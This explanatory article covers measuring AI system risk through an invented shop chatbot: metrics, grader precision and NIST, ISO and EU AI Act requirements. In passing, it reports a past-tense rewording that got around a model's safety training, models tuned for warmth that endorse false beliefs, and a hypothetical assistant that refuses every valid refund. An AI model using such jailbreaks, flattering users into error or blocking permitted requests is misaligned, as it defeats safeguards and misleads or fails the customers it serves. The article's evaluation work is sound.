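# Measuring the risk of AI systems: choosing metrics, stating confidence, detecting failures and documenting limits

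## What it means to measure the risk of an AI system

Measuring the risk of an AI system means finding out how often it fails and how much harm the failures do. Companies that train large AI models do this work, as do the far more numerous businesses and public bodies that build products on those models. Regulators and outside researchers check some of the results.

People who measure the risk of AI systems look for a few dramatic failures, such as help with building a weapon, but most of the failures they look for are mundane. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents, and a system that cited reduced fares for bereaved passengers when no such fares existed. A mistake like that is easy to spot once a customer complains, but it is much harder to predict how often it will happen.

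Take an invented online shop with a support assistant: a chatbot that runs on another company's language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. It answers questions about orders and shop policy, and it can issue refunds. Its conversations end like this:

| Outcome | Share of conversations | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
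| Correct handling | 90% | 90,000 |
| Misstatement of shop policy | 4% | 4,000 |
| Wrong refund | 2% | 2,000 |
| Customer's problem left unsolved | about 4% | about 4,000 |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | very rare | very few |

Nobody hands the shop these figures. It has to estimate them from tests and records.

### Risk and accuracy

Risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, uses a slightly wider definition that includes good consequences as well as bad ones. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers only harm, which is what a shop worried about failures needs.

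Neither definition fixes how to do the combining. The simplest way is to multiply and add:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here each p is the share of conversations that end in one kind of failure, each s is the harm from that failure, and R is the average harm per conversation. This works tolerably for wrong refunds, which are frequent and whose harm can be measured in money, but badly for data disclosures. For those, the shop would multiply a tiny probability it can barely estimate by a large harm it can only guess at, and the guess would dominate the total. The shop does better to list data disclosures separately.

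An accuracy score doesn't account for the severity of failures. The assistant's accuracy is 90%, the share of conversations it handles correctly, and every other conversation counts as one failure, however serious. Suppose an update lets the assistant solve nearly all the problems it used to leave unsolved but doubles wrong refunds to 4% of conversations. Accuracy rises to about 92%, but the shop now pays out 4,000 wrong refunds a month instead of 2,000. Whether the shop is better off depends on how much a wrong refund costs compared with an unsolved problem, which accuracy doesn't measure. Similarly, ten extra data disclosures a month would lower accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

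Risk combines the probability of a failure with its severity, and testing mostly measures the probability. An evaluation is a planned test that produces evidence about how an AI system behaves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment because evaluation establishes whether failures actually occur, how often and under which conditions. People who know the consequences, such as the shop's accountants and lawyers or the customers themselves, have to judge severity.

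Knowing an AI system's legal category does not replace measuring its risk. *Risk levels*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications that face few or no rules under the AI Act. That judgement covers a type of product, and a particular chatbot with access to the refund system may still lose its owner a good deal of money. A lack of measurements is not evidence of low risk either, since, as NIST points out, a risk that nobody can measure properly may be high or low.

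### The model and the system

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and users. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

The shop's assistant consists of a model, instructions containing the shop's returns policy, a tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. Any of these can cause a failure. If the instructions still contain last year's returns period, the model may follow them perfectly and still give the customer a wrong answer, and no test of the model alone would find the error. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the more general point that tests of models miss failures in data collection or in the way the parts fit together.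 The surrounding parts can also lower the risk. For example, a payment tool that rejects any refund larger than the original price limits the damage from a bad decision by the model.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that isolating the model from the rest of the system will become harder and less useful, since developers often do not disclose how their systems work internally and the parts may be hard to separate. It still supports separate tests of particular mental abilities, because they can help explain why a system failed. For release decisions, though, it calls for testing the whole system on the tasks it will perform.

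A test result therefore applies only to the set-up that was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying the tested system by name and version, and counts its settings, tools and any limits on computing as part of the test conditions. If the shop's supplier replaces the model in March, the results from February describe a system the shop no longer uses.

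### Why ordinary software is easier to test

A conventional program that calculates refunds is fairly easy to check. A developer writes down an input and the output that the rules require, then runs the program to see whether it produces that output. A program that passes will normally keep passing as long as nobody changes the code or the environment it runs in.

The assistant can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, even when the system hasn't changed. This is because a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the system usually picks among the likely pieces partly at random. If a question about returns gets a wrong answer one time in 25, a tester who asks it once has a 96% chance of missing the fault.

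Testers also have no complete specification to test against. The shop can write a returns policy, but it cannot specify the correct reply to every message a customer might send. Training does not fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues explain that the mathematical goal of training captures only part of what developers want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word when developers want an accurate and helpful product. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists differences from traditional software, including that it is difficult to decide what to test and that "ground truth", the correct answer to compare an output with, may not exist. Small changes in wording also affect how a model responds. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

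Conditions of use also differ from test conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, stayed close to those of the unadjusted versions. A shop might ask for this kind of friendly tone, and the standard scores would not reveal the increase in errors.

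### Tests before release and monitoring after it

A pilot by NIST (2025) shows how much an AI system's measured risk can differ between tests and realistic use. It tested chatbots in three ways. For a travel planner, one test used five fixed questions about a trip to Baltimore. In another, human testers tried to trick the chatbot into stating falsehoods, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. In the third, people used it to plan their own travel. On a scale where 10 is the greatest risk, it scored 0.72 on the fixed questions, 2.88 under attack and 2.36 in realistic use.

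Fixed questions appeared to understate the risk of one chatbot in the pilot and overstate the risk of another, a meal planner that scored 6.30 on fixed questions, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in realistic use. The scores for the two human-led tests included the testers' own opinions, which were not available for the fixed questions, but both differences remain when only the labels from NIST's trained annotators are counted. The pilot was small and its scores do not allow comparisons between chatbots, but the results suggest that a simple correction, such as adding a safety margin to every laboratory result, is unlikely to work.

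Even the most realistic of these tests used recruited people following instructions. Some real customers are angry or only half remember their order numbers, and some will try to get money they are not owed. Monitoring, which is any measurement of a system after it has been put to use, catches what the tests missed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* acknowledges that testing before release identifies some classes of failure, but argues that it cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex surroundings.

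However, the shop cannot wait until after release to set up monitoring. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about failures and exposure (the number of chances a failure had to occur) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the shop records only complaints, it may learn in June that 300 customers reported a wrong refund, but not know how many refunds the assistant issued or how many customers kept money that was not theirs without reporting it.

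### What a system can do and what it usually does

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. For example, a customer service assistant may be able to state the returns policy perfectly and still tend to give way when a customer insists on an exception.

Capabilities and propensities call for different tests. To measure a capability, evaluators adjust the prompts, tools and settings until they see the best the system can do, a process called elicitation. To measure a propensity, they should leave the settings as customers will find them. The shop can use the first test to learn whether better instructions could fix a problem, and the second to learn how many customers will run into it until it is fixed.

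Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. The standard formula for the chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success depends on the difference. More capability always helps. With a tendency, there can be too much as well as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill with an ideal band in the middle. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too cautious takes the first, a reckless one takes the third, and both lose out. Generosity with refunds has the same shape: too little of it leaves customers without money they are owed, and too much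 produces the 2% of wrong refunds.

In experiments on six families of models, measurements of tendency and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The researchers had deliberately shifted the models' tendencies in one direction or the other, and they measured those tendencies using questions written to be so easy that ability would hardly matter. The everyday tendencies of a model used in a shop will be weaker and harder to distinguish from mistakes.

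### Flagged failures and real failures

Someone has to decide which conversations were failures. The grader, as evaluators call whoever or whatever marks the outputs, may be a person, a program or another language model. After release, an automatic alarm may do a similar job on live conversations. All of them make mistakes, and a two-by-two table keeps track of these. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 of the assistant's conversations, of which 100 are real failures:

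| | Real failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that the grader correctly lets pass: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real failures: 80 of 125, or 64%.

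Precision depends on how common the failure is. An alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity might look only for wrong refunds, which occur in 20 of 1,000 conversations. It would catch 16 of them but also flag 49 of the other 980 conversations. Only 16 of its 65 flags would be right, so precision would fall to about 25%. For something as rare as a data disclosure, an alarm of this quality would be wrong nearly every time it went off, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

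### Two meanings of confidence

Confidence can mean how certain the evaluator is of a test result. If the shop checks a sample of conversations and finds wrong refunds in 2% of them, the rate across all conversations might be somewhat lower or higher. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the measured rate.

Confidence can also mean the probability a system gives that its own answer is right. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that an item is returnable and attach a 95% probability to that answer. This stated confidence is well calibrated if about 95% of the answers given at 95% turn out to be right.

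An evaluator's confidence can be justified even when the assistant's is not. For example, after checking thousands of answers, an evaluator may be very sure that the assistant is greatly overconfident.

### The order of the work

Before seeing any results, when it has no figure to defend yet, the shop chooses which failures to measure and what rate of each it would accept. It then tests the whole assistant and states how uncertain the results are. Once customers are using the assistant, the shop monitors it. It documents what it found and what it did not test, so that someone who was not involved can check the reasoning. Finally, it decides whether to keep the assistant running as it is, restrict it, repair it or switch it off. In practice, the shop makes this decision first at release and again whenever monitoring finds a failure that the tests missed.

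## What risk management frameworks and laws ask organisations to measure

When the shop chooses which failures to measure, it can borrow from several published lists. Governments and standards bodies have written risk management frameworks, which describe how an organisation should find, measure and deal with risks, and the European Union has put similar duties into law. These documents give plenty of help with what to measure but rarely state how many failures are acceptable, so the shop has to decide whether wrong refunds in 2% of conversations are too many.

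### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and suitable for organisations of every size and industry. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities. At the shop, a named executive would answer for the decision to let the assistant pay refunds.
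- MAP covers the purpose of the system, the people it affects, and the likelihood and size of each possible harm. It ends in a first decision about whether to go ahead at all.
- MEASURE covers testing before release and regular measurement afterwards.
- MANAGE covers the response. The organisation can reduce a risk, transfer it (for example, to an insurer), avoid it or accept it, and it needs a way to switch the system off.

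NIST expects most organisations to set up GOVERN first and then start with MAP, but does not insist on an order. It also says the actions are not a checklist and an organisation may select only some of the categories. A supplier who tells the shop "we follow the NIST framework" has therefore told it very little. The shop should ask which parts the supplier follows and what it found.

The shop has particular reason to ask because it did not build the model. NIST warns that a developer's risk metrics may not match those of the company using the system, and that the developer may not disclose how it measured risk. For example, the supplier may have good data on how often its model helps with dangerous requests but none on how often it misreads a returns policy.

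### What MEASURE contains

MEASURE has four categories, which NIST divides into 22 subcategories:

| Category | What the organisation should achieve |
|---|---|
| 1. Methods and metrics | Choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and record what goes unmeasured (1.1). Check regularly that metrics and controls still work (1.2). Involve people who did not build the system (1.3). |
| 2. Evaluation of the system | Document test sets, metrics and tools (2.1). Protect human participants and make sure they represent the relevant population (2.2). Measure performance in conditions like those of real use (2.3). Monitor the system in use (2.4). Show that it is valid and reliable (2.5) and safe (2.6). Assess security (2.7), transparency and accountability (2.8), the explanation of the model and its outputs (2.9), privacy (2.10), fairness (2.11) and environmental impact (2.12). Check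 whether the measurement process works (2.13). |
| 3. Tracking over time | Keep looking for known and new risks (3.1), including those that current methods measure badly (3.2). Let users report problems and appeal against outcomes, and use their reports in the metrics (3.3). |
| 4. Feedback on the measurements | Fit the measurements to the place of use, with advice from experts and users (4.1). Have experts help judge whether the system performs as intended (4.2). Record measurable improvements and declines (4.3). |

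Each subcategory describes a result and leaves the method open. Subcategory 2.11, for example, calls for an evaluation of fairness and bias but does not specify which groups to compare or how large a difference matters. NIST offers more detail in a Playbook of suggested actions, which is also voluntary. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, sorts the Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE into four broad recommendations. This list is easier to work from than the framework. Its suggestions for 2.11 include comparing error rates and deciding in advance what to do if the differences between groups exceed an acceptable level.

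NIST asks organisations to check whether their measurements are any good in 1.2, in 2.13 and throughout category 4. A metric can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose the shop counts a conversation as a success if the customer does not ask for a human. A customer who gives up in disgust then counts as a success. The shop could not find this mistake in its figures, but it probably would if it phoned a few customers.

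### Recording what goes unmeasured

Under Subcategory 1.1, the organisation selects ways to measure the risks it identified under MAP, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure.

NIST's *Measure*, the relevant chapter of the Playbook, adds that the organisation should justify each omission. It also suggests recording the metrics that the organisation considered and rejected, and setting acceptable limits for performance along with the corrections to make if the system goes beyond them. The shop's record might begin like this:

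| Failure | Does the shop measure it? | Reason or method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Yes | Staff check a sample of conversations against the refund rules |
| Misstatements of shop policy | Yes | Staff compare the assistant's answers with the current policy |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Not as a rate | Too rare to show up in a sample the shop can afford, so the shop tests the order look-up tool instead |
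| Wrong answers in Portuguese | No | Very few customers write in Portuguese, and the assistant passes them to staff |

The shop cannot measure the rate of data disclosures with the staff it has. It could measure errors in Portuguese but has decided not to. A manager who reads the record a year later can revisit that decision if the shop starts selling in Portugal. Without the record, the manager might see no reported errors in Portuguese and assume somebody had looked for them.

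NIST has no test for whether a justification is good enough, so an organisation could write "too expensive". Even then, the record has some value because an outsider can see the excuse and challenge it.

Organisations are also responsible for setting acceptable limits. NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its goals. Where laws or industry rules do not set a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one. This flexibility is useful because no single error rate could suit both a shop and a hospital, but it also weakens the requirements that depend on the limit. Under subcategory 2.6, an organisation should show that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance. A shop that declared itself willing to tolerate wrong refunds in 10% of conversations would meet that part easily. NIST is firmer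 where severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present, saying that development and use should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

### Three subcategories applied to the assistant

Subcategory 2.3 calls for measuring a system in conditions similar to those in which it is used. For the shop, that means testing the whole assistant, with its current instructions and a copy of the refund tool that moves no real money. The test messages should include the misspelled and incomplete ones that customers send. Winters and Fergusson's suggestions under 2.3 include documenting the differences between the test setting and the real one. If all the test conversations end after one question, the shop should write that down, since customers who argue for ten minutes may get different results.

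Subcategory 2.6 concerns safety, including whether a system fails safely when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. The shop can test this by disconnecting the order database and asking for refunds. An assistant that fails safely will pass the customer to a person instead of refunding whatever price the customer claims to have paid. The suggested actions also include testing under heavy load, repeating the conditions of past incidents and measuring how long the organisation takes to respond. The assistant makes about 67 wrong refunds a day, so if an update doubled that rate and the shop took three days to notice, the delay would result in about 200 extra wrong refunds.

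Privacy comes under 2.10. Testers at the shop can log in as one customer and try to extract another customer's address, but a handful of failed attempts would be weak evidence that the assistant protects this data. One suggested action is to monitor internal queries for patterns that isolate personal records. The shop could have the look-up tool log whose record the assistant opens and compare it with the identity of the logged-in customer. A mismatch shows that the assistant opened another customer's record, though not necessarily that it disclosed anything. Mismatches are probably more common than disclosures, and the shop can count them without asking anyone to judge what the assistant wrote.

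### The revision and the name "super intelligence"

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and, as NIST reports, to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The clearest target in version 1.0 is a category of GOVERN about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. None of the 22 subcategories of MEASURE uses the listed terms, and the closest is 2.12, on environmental impact. Fairness testing under 2.11 is separate from workforce diversity, although someone reading the instruction broadly might want to change it too.

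On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comment. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The subcategory numbers may change, so an organisation that files its test results under them should record that the numbers come from version 1.0.

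SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in its documents where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Its guidance from early 2026 still refers to AI. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), in September 2026. The page now has the new term as its title, and later announcements use it too.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but NIST and at least one other US agency apply the new term, super intelligence (SI), much more widely. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists it alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains as an ordinary part of managing a company's technology risks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts harm from malfunctions and unintended actions among SI incidents, which seems to include a chatbot paying the wrong refund.

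The clearest example is a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, for examiners judging how banks use "Super Intelligence" in everyday business, including customer service (OCC, 2026). It covers testing, performance monitoring, documentation and outside suppliers. A bank with an assistant like the shop's can therefore expect examiners to ask about its measurements, even though the NIST framework is voluntary.

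### NIST AI 800-2 and its critics

The risk framework calls for an organisation to test its system but does not explain how to run the test. NIST began to provide that guidance on 30 January 2026 with a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program runs the benchmark and scores the outputs. Other NIST documents cover choosing measurements (AI 200-2), statistics (AI 800-3) and monitoring after release (AI 800-4).

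NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft of voluntary practices for technical staff at companies that build, use or independently test AI systems. The draft's three sections cover defining an evaluation's objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

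Eighteen civil rights and consumer groups replied in the National Fair Housing Alliance's joint *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, had tried out the guidance by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes come in the guidance's first section, where the evaluator defines what to measure. If nobody thinks to look for discrimination at that point, even a perfectly run test can miss it.

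The groups therefore want NIST to name two kinds of test for high-stakes uses, one for disparate treatment and one for disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that a system gives different outputs for identical requests from people in different protected groups, and disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups. The shop could easily test for disparate treatment by submitting the same refund request under different names. An overall rate of 2% wrong refunds would not show whether the assistant accepted some customers' claims more readily than others'.

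Other requests in the letter go beyond automated benchmarks. They include required monitoring after release, human review and advice on what to do when a test uncovers harm. NIST can fairly answer that the draft covers one type of evaluation, which NIST has acknowledged cannot meet every objective. It has since begun work on another type. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced in November, seeks comments on a draft about uplift, the extra ability that a system gives its users. That answer works less well for the complaint about discrimination, because choosing an objective is clearly within the scope of AI 800-2.

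The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026. Unlike AI 800-2, which critics could read, this framework was still unreleased the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether it contained better tests or stricter limits.

### International standards and European law

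Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) address similar topics to the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, how and when. An independent auditor can certify that it meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from which NIST also adapted its definition of risk.

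An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about the organisation's process. If the shop's supplier has one, the shop can reasonably expect the supplier to have a routine for measuring failures and acting on the results, but it cannot learn from the certificate how often the model fails.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the articles that demand the most measurement apply to high-risk systems. The shop's assistant is probably not one of these, given how the German regulator classifies customer service chatbots. The position would change if the shop used the same model to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the shop built such a system and put it into service under its own name, it would have the duties of a provider:

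- Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.
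- Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The firm numbers in these four articles are deadlines, and none of the articles sets a maximum error rate for a credit decision. But Article 9 goes further than the NIST framework in one important respect, because it legally requires a provider to choose its threshold before seeing the results.

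As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already had their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Companies can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their product.

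Developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as the one behind the shop's assistant, have separate duties under the Act. They can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter describes a good model evaluation. The results should be internally valid (the test supports the conclusion about what happened in it), externally valid (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducible. Evaluators must also make a serious attempt to draw out the model's capabilities (elicitation), so that a weak result does not just reflect a badly written prompt.

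The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have the strictest duties, including evaluating their models, but the threshold does not determine what result is good enough. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, these developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

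| Document | Status | Who decides what result is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | The organisation, within any legal limits |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | The organisation running the test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance without certification | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15, 72 and 73 | Binding for high-risk systems | The provider, in advance and subject to review by the authorities |
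| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but supports compliance with binding duties | The developer, with a justification |

### Whether frameworks reduce harm

Critics object that nobody has shown that frameworks like these make AI systems less harmful. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report published by NIST, largely supports this objection. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. Lane, an economist, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, and its contents do not necessarily reflect the agency's views. Lane also quotes an earlier NIST plan, according to which few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had focused on measurement and none addressed the effects of deployed systems on society.

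Lane writes about standards from formal standards bodies, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is a different kind of document, but measuring its effect would raise the same difficulties. Organisations that adopt a framework may be more careful, or richer, than those that do not. AI systems also change quickly, so an improvement after adoption may come from a better model. Lane recommends taking measurements before a standard takes effect and finding a comparison group that the standard does not affect.

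Another difficulty is that frameworks tell organisations to look for failures, so adopting one can increase the number recorded. Suppose the shop has been counting only complaints and knows of a few hundred wrong refunds a month. It adopts the NIST framework, starts checking a proper sample and finds that the true figure is about 2,000. Its recorded errors have risen several times over, although the assistant is no worse. A researcher who compared recorded incidents at companies with and without the framework could easily conclude that the framework causes harm.

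The case for frameworks therefore rests mostly on evidence about the practices they recommend. In NFHA's housing test, people who checked the raw data by hand caught invented content and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. In NIST's pilot, the travel planner appeared much less risky on fixed questions than in realistic use, which supports the advice in subcategory 2.3. These small pieces of evidence show only that better measurement finds more failures, which somebody still has to fix.

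Whether organisations do this depends on their incentives, which the frameworks address only weakly. In comments on a 2022 draft of the NIST framework, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all. It also asked NIST to address the conflict between managing risk and making a profit. The final version does ask organisations to decide whether to proceed and to consider alternatives without AI. But NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself provide the right incentives. It also warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements. For example, an organisation that mainly wants to satisfy an auditor has reason to choose a metric on which it already does well.

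The critics are right that good studies are lacking, but this does not show that frameworks fail. Listing the failures it does not measure would take the shop an afternoon and would probably be useful whatever later research finds. Certification costs far more and would be hard to justify by reduced harm alone, although large customers may insist on it.

A reasonable study would be feasible. Lane notes that randomised trials can be very expensive, and that studies using existing data can be much cheaper. A supplier that provides assistants to hundreds of shops could introduce a framework's practices in a randomly chosen half of them first. The same outside graders could then check a sample of conversations from every shop, so that shops would not appear to have more failures just because they looked harder for them.

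## Deciding what to measure and what result is acceptable

To limit a harm, the shop has to turn it into a number it can test, which takes five steps. It starts by naming the harm and who suffers it. It then names the construct, the property of the assistant that would prevent the harm. Next it picks a metric, the rule that turns the assistant's behaviour into a number, and a test method that can supply the data. Finally, it sets a threshold, a result at which its decision would change. For two of the assistant's failures, the steps might look like this:

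| Step | Wrong refunds | Data disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The shop pays out money it does not owe | A stranger learns a customer's address or purchases |
| Construct | Following the refund rules | Keeping each customer's data from everyone else |
| Metric | Share of conversations with a refund the rules do not allow | Disclosures per 100,000 conversations |
| Test method | Realistic conversations with a copy of the refund tool | Deliberate attempts to extract data, and checks of the look-up tool's logs |
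| Threshold | The rate below which prevention would cost more than it saves | 1 per 100,000 conversations |

Each step can leave something out. The refund metric counts only money that the shop should not have paid, so an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score despite breaking the refund rules. The shop also needs to measure the share of valid refund requests that the assistant refuses.

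The shop also has to decide whether to measure wrong refunds as a share of conversations or as a share of refunds. Wrong refunds occur in 2% of conversations, but many customers never ask for a refund. If one conversation in ten ended in a refund, 20% of refunds would be wrong. The shop can use the share of conversations to predict its monthly losses, and the share of refunds to decide how far to trust the assistant with the payment tool.

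### What the failures cost

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $40 on average and a data disclosure costs $20,000 in legal fees, compensation and staff time. Suppose also that the assistant discloses another customer's data in 1 of every 10,000 conversations.

| Failure | Number a month | Cost of each | Monthly loss | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 2,000 | $40 | $80,000 | 2 percentage points |
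| Data disclosure | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 | 0.01 percentage points |

The assistant makes 200 wrong refunds for every disclosure, but the disclosures cost two and a half times as much in total. Accuracy counts every error equally, so a development team whose bonus depends on accuracy will work on refunds. Halving the number of wrong refunds would raise accuracy by one percentage point and save $40,000 a month. Stopping every disclosure would save $200,000 a month but barely change accuracy.

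Both numbers used to calculate the $200,000 are guesses, but the shop can check how wrong they would have to be to change the ranking of the losses. Disclosures remain the larger loss unless each one costs less than $8,000 or there are fewer than four a month.

A monthly average also doesn't show when cases occur. Disclosures may not occur as steadily as wrong refunds do. A faulty update to the order look-up tool could expose 120 customers in one afternoon after a year without a case. The average would still be ten a month, but the shop would face a bill of $2.4 million at once.

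The shop sets a target of at most one disclosure a month, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. This would cut the expected loss to $20,000 a month, and staff could deal with each case individually. No test could show that the assistant meets a target of zero, and the shop would have to be willing to switch the assistant off after the first disclosure. Even the target of one a month is hard to verify, because showing that disclosures are this rare takes a very large number of test conversations. After release, if disclosures happen independently, an assistant that averages exactly one disclosure a month will still have two or more in about one month out of four.

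The shop can compare the cost of wrong refunds with the cost of preventing them. Each percentage point of wrong refunds costs $40,000 a month. If the shop could halve the rate by paying $10,000 a month for a stricter refund tool, 2% would be too high. If the only remedy were to have staff approve every refund, at $100,000 a month, the shop might reasonably accept 2%. The shop should also account for the valid refunds that a stricter tool would block.

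### Choosing between metrics

NIST keeps an online catalogue of many metrics, sorted by the quality they concern, such as safety or privacy, and by stage in a system's life, but it does not endorse any of them. Two of the metrics are called "attack success rate". One is the share of test cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to their identity or sensitive details, and the other is the percentage of hostile inputs that a system misclassifies. A supplier who advertises an attack success rate of 2% could mean either, but only the first concerns the privacy of the shop's customers.

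When the shop chooses an alarm or a grader, it often has to trade sensitivity, the share of real failures caught, against precision, the share of flags that are right. Either can look perfect alone. An alarm that flags every conversation has 100% sensitivity, and one that flags a single obvious failure all year has 100% precision. The costs help to settle the matter. If a staff member spends $5 of working time checking a flag, and the check comes early enough to prevent the loss, checking pays when

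precision × cost of the failure > $5

Precision must exceed 5/40, or 12.5%, for wrong refunds, but only 5/20,000, or 1 in 4,000, for data disclosures. The shop should therefore favour sensitivity when it looks for disclosures, although this calculation assumes that staff read every flag with equal care, even after thousands of them.

Another choice is whether to measure average or worst-case performance. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes a tradition of testing, common in work on self-driving cars, that concentrates on extreme results and tries to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Such guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. Without that understanding, the shop can only report the worst result it has seen, which tends to get worse the longer testers look. A version of the assistant that leaks no data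 in 50 attempts to extract it is not necessarily safer than one that first leaks data on the 300th attempt.

NIST's pilot, which tested chatbots with fixed questions, attacks and realistic use, shows how much the method of combining scores matters. In the example results NIST published, each chatbot's overall risk score is the worst of its three test scores. The meal planner therefore scored 6.30 out of 10 overall, which was its score on eight fixed requests about hamburgers and hot dogs. Averaging its three scores would give about 4.2. A cautious buyer might prefer the worst score, but would need to see all three to know what to fix.

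One score for all customers can also hide poor results for one group. The assistant misstates shop policy in 4% of conversations overall, but the rate could be 3% in the 90,000 conversations with fluent English speakers and 13% in the 10,000 with people writing in a second language. Scoring each group separately would show any difference, but it requires larger samples, and a shop that compares thirty groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance.

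Conventional cut-offs can't determine whether such a difference is acceptable. NIST's catalogue includes Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gap between 3% and 13% gives a d of about 0.5, which counts as medium even though second-language customers get wrong answers more than four times as often.

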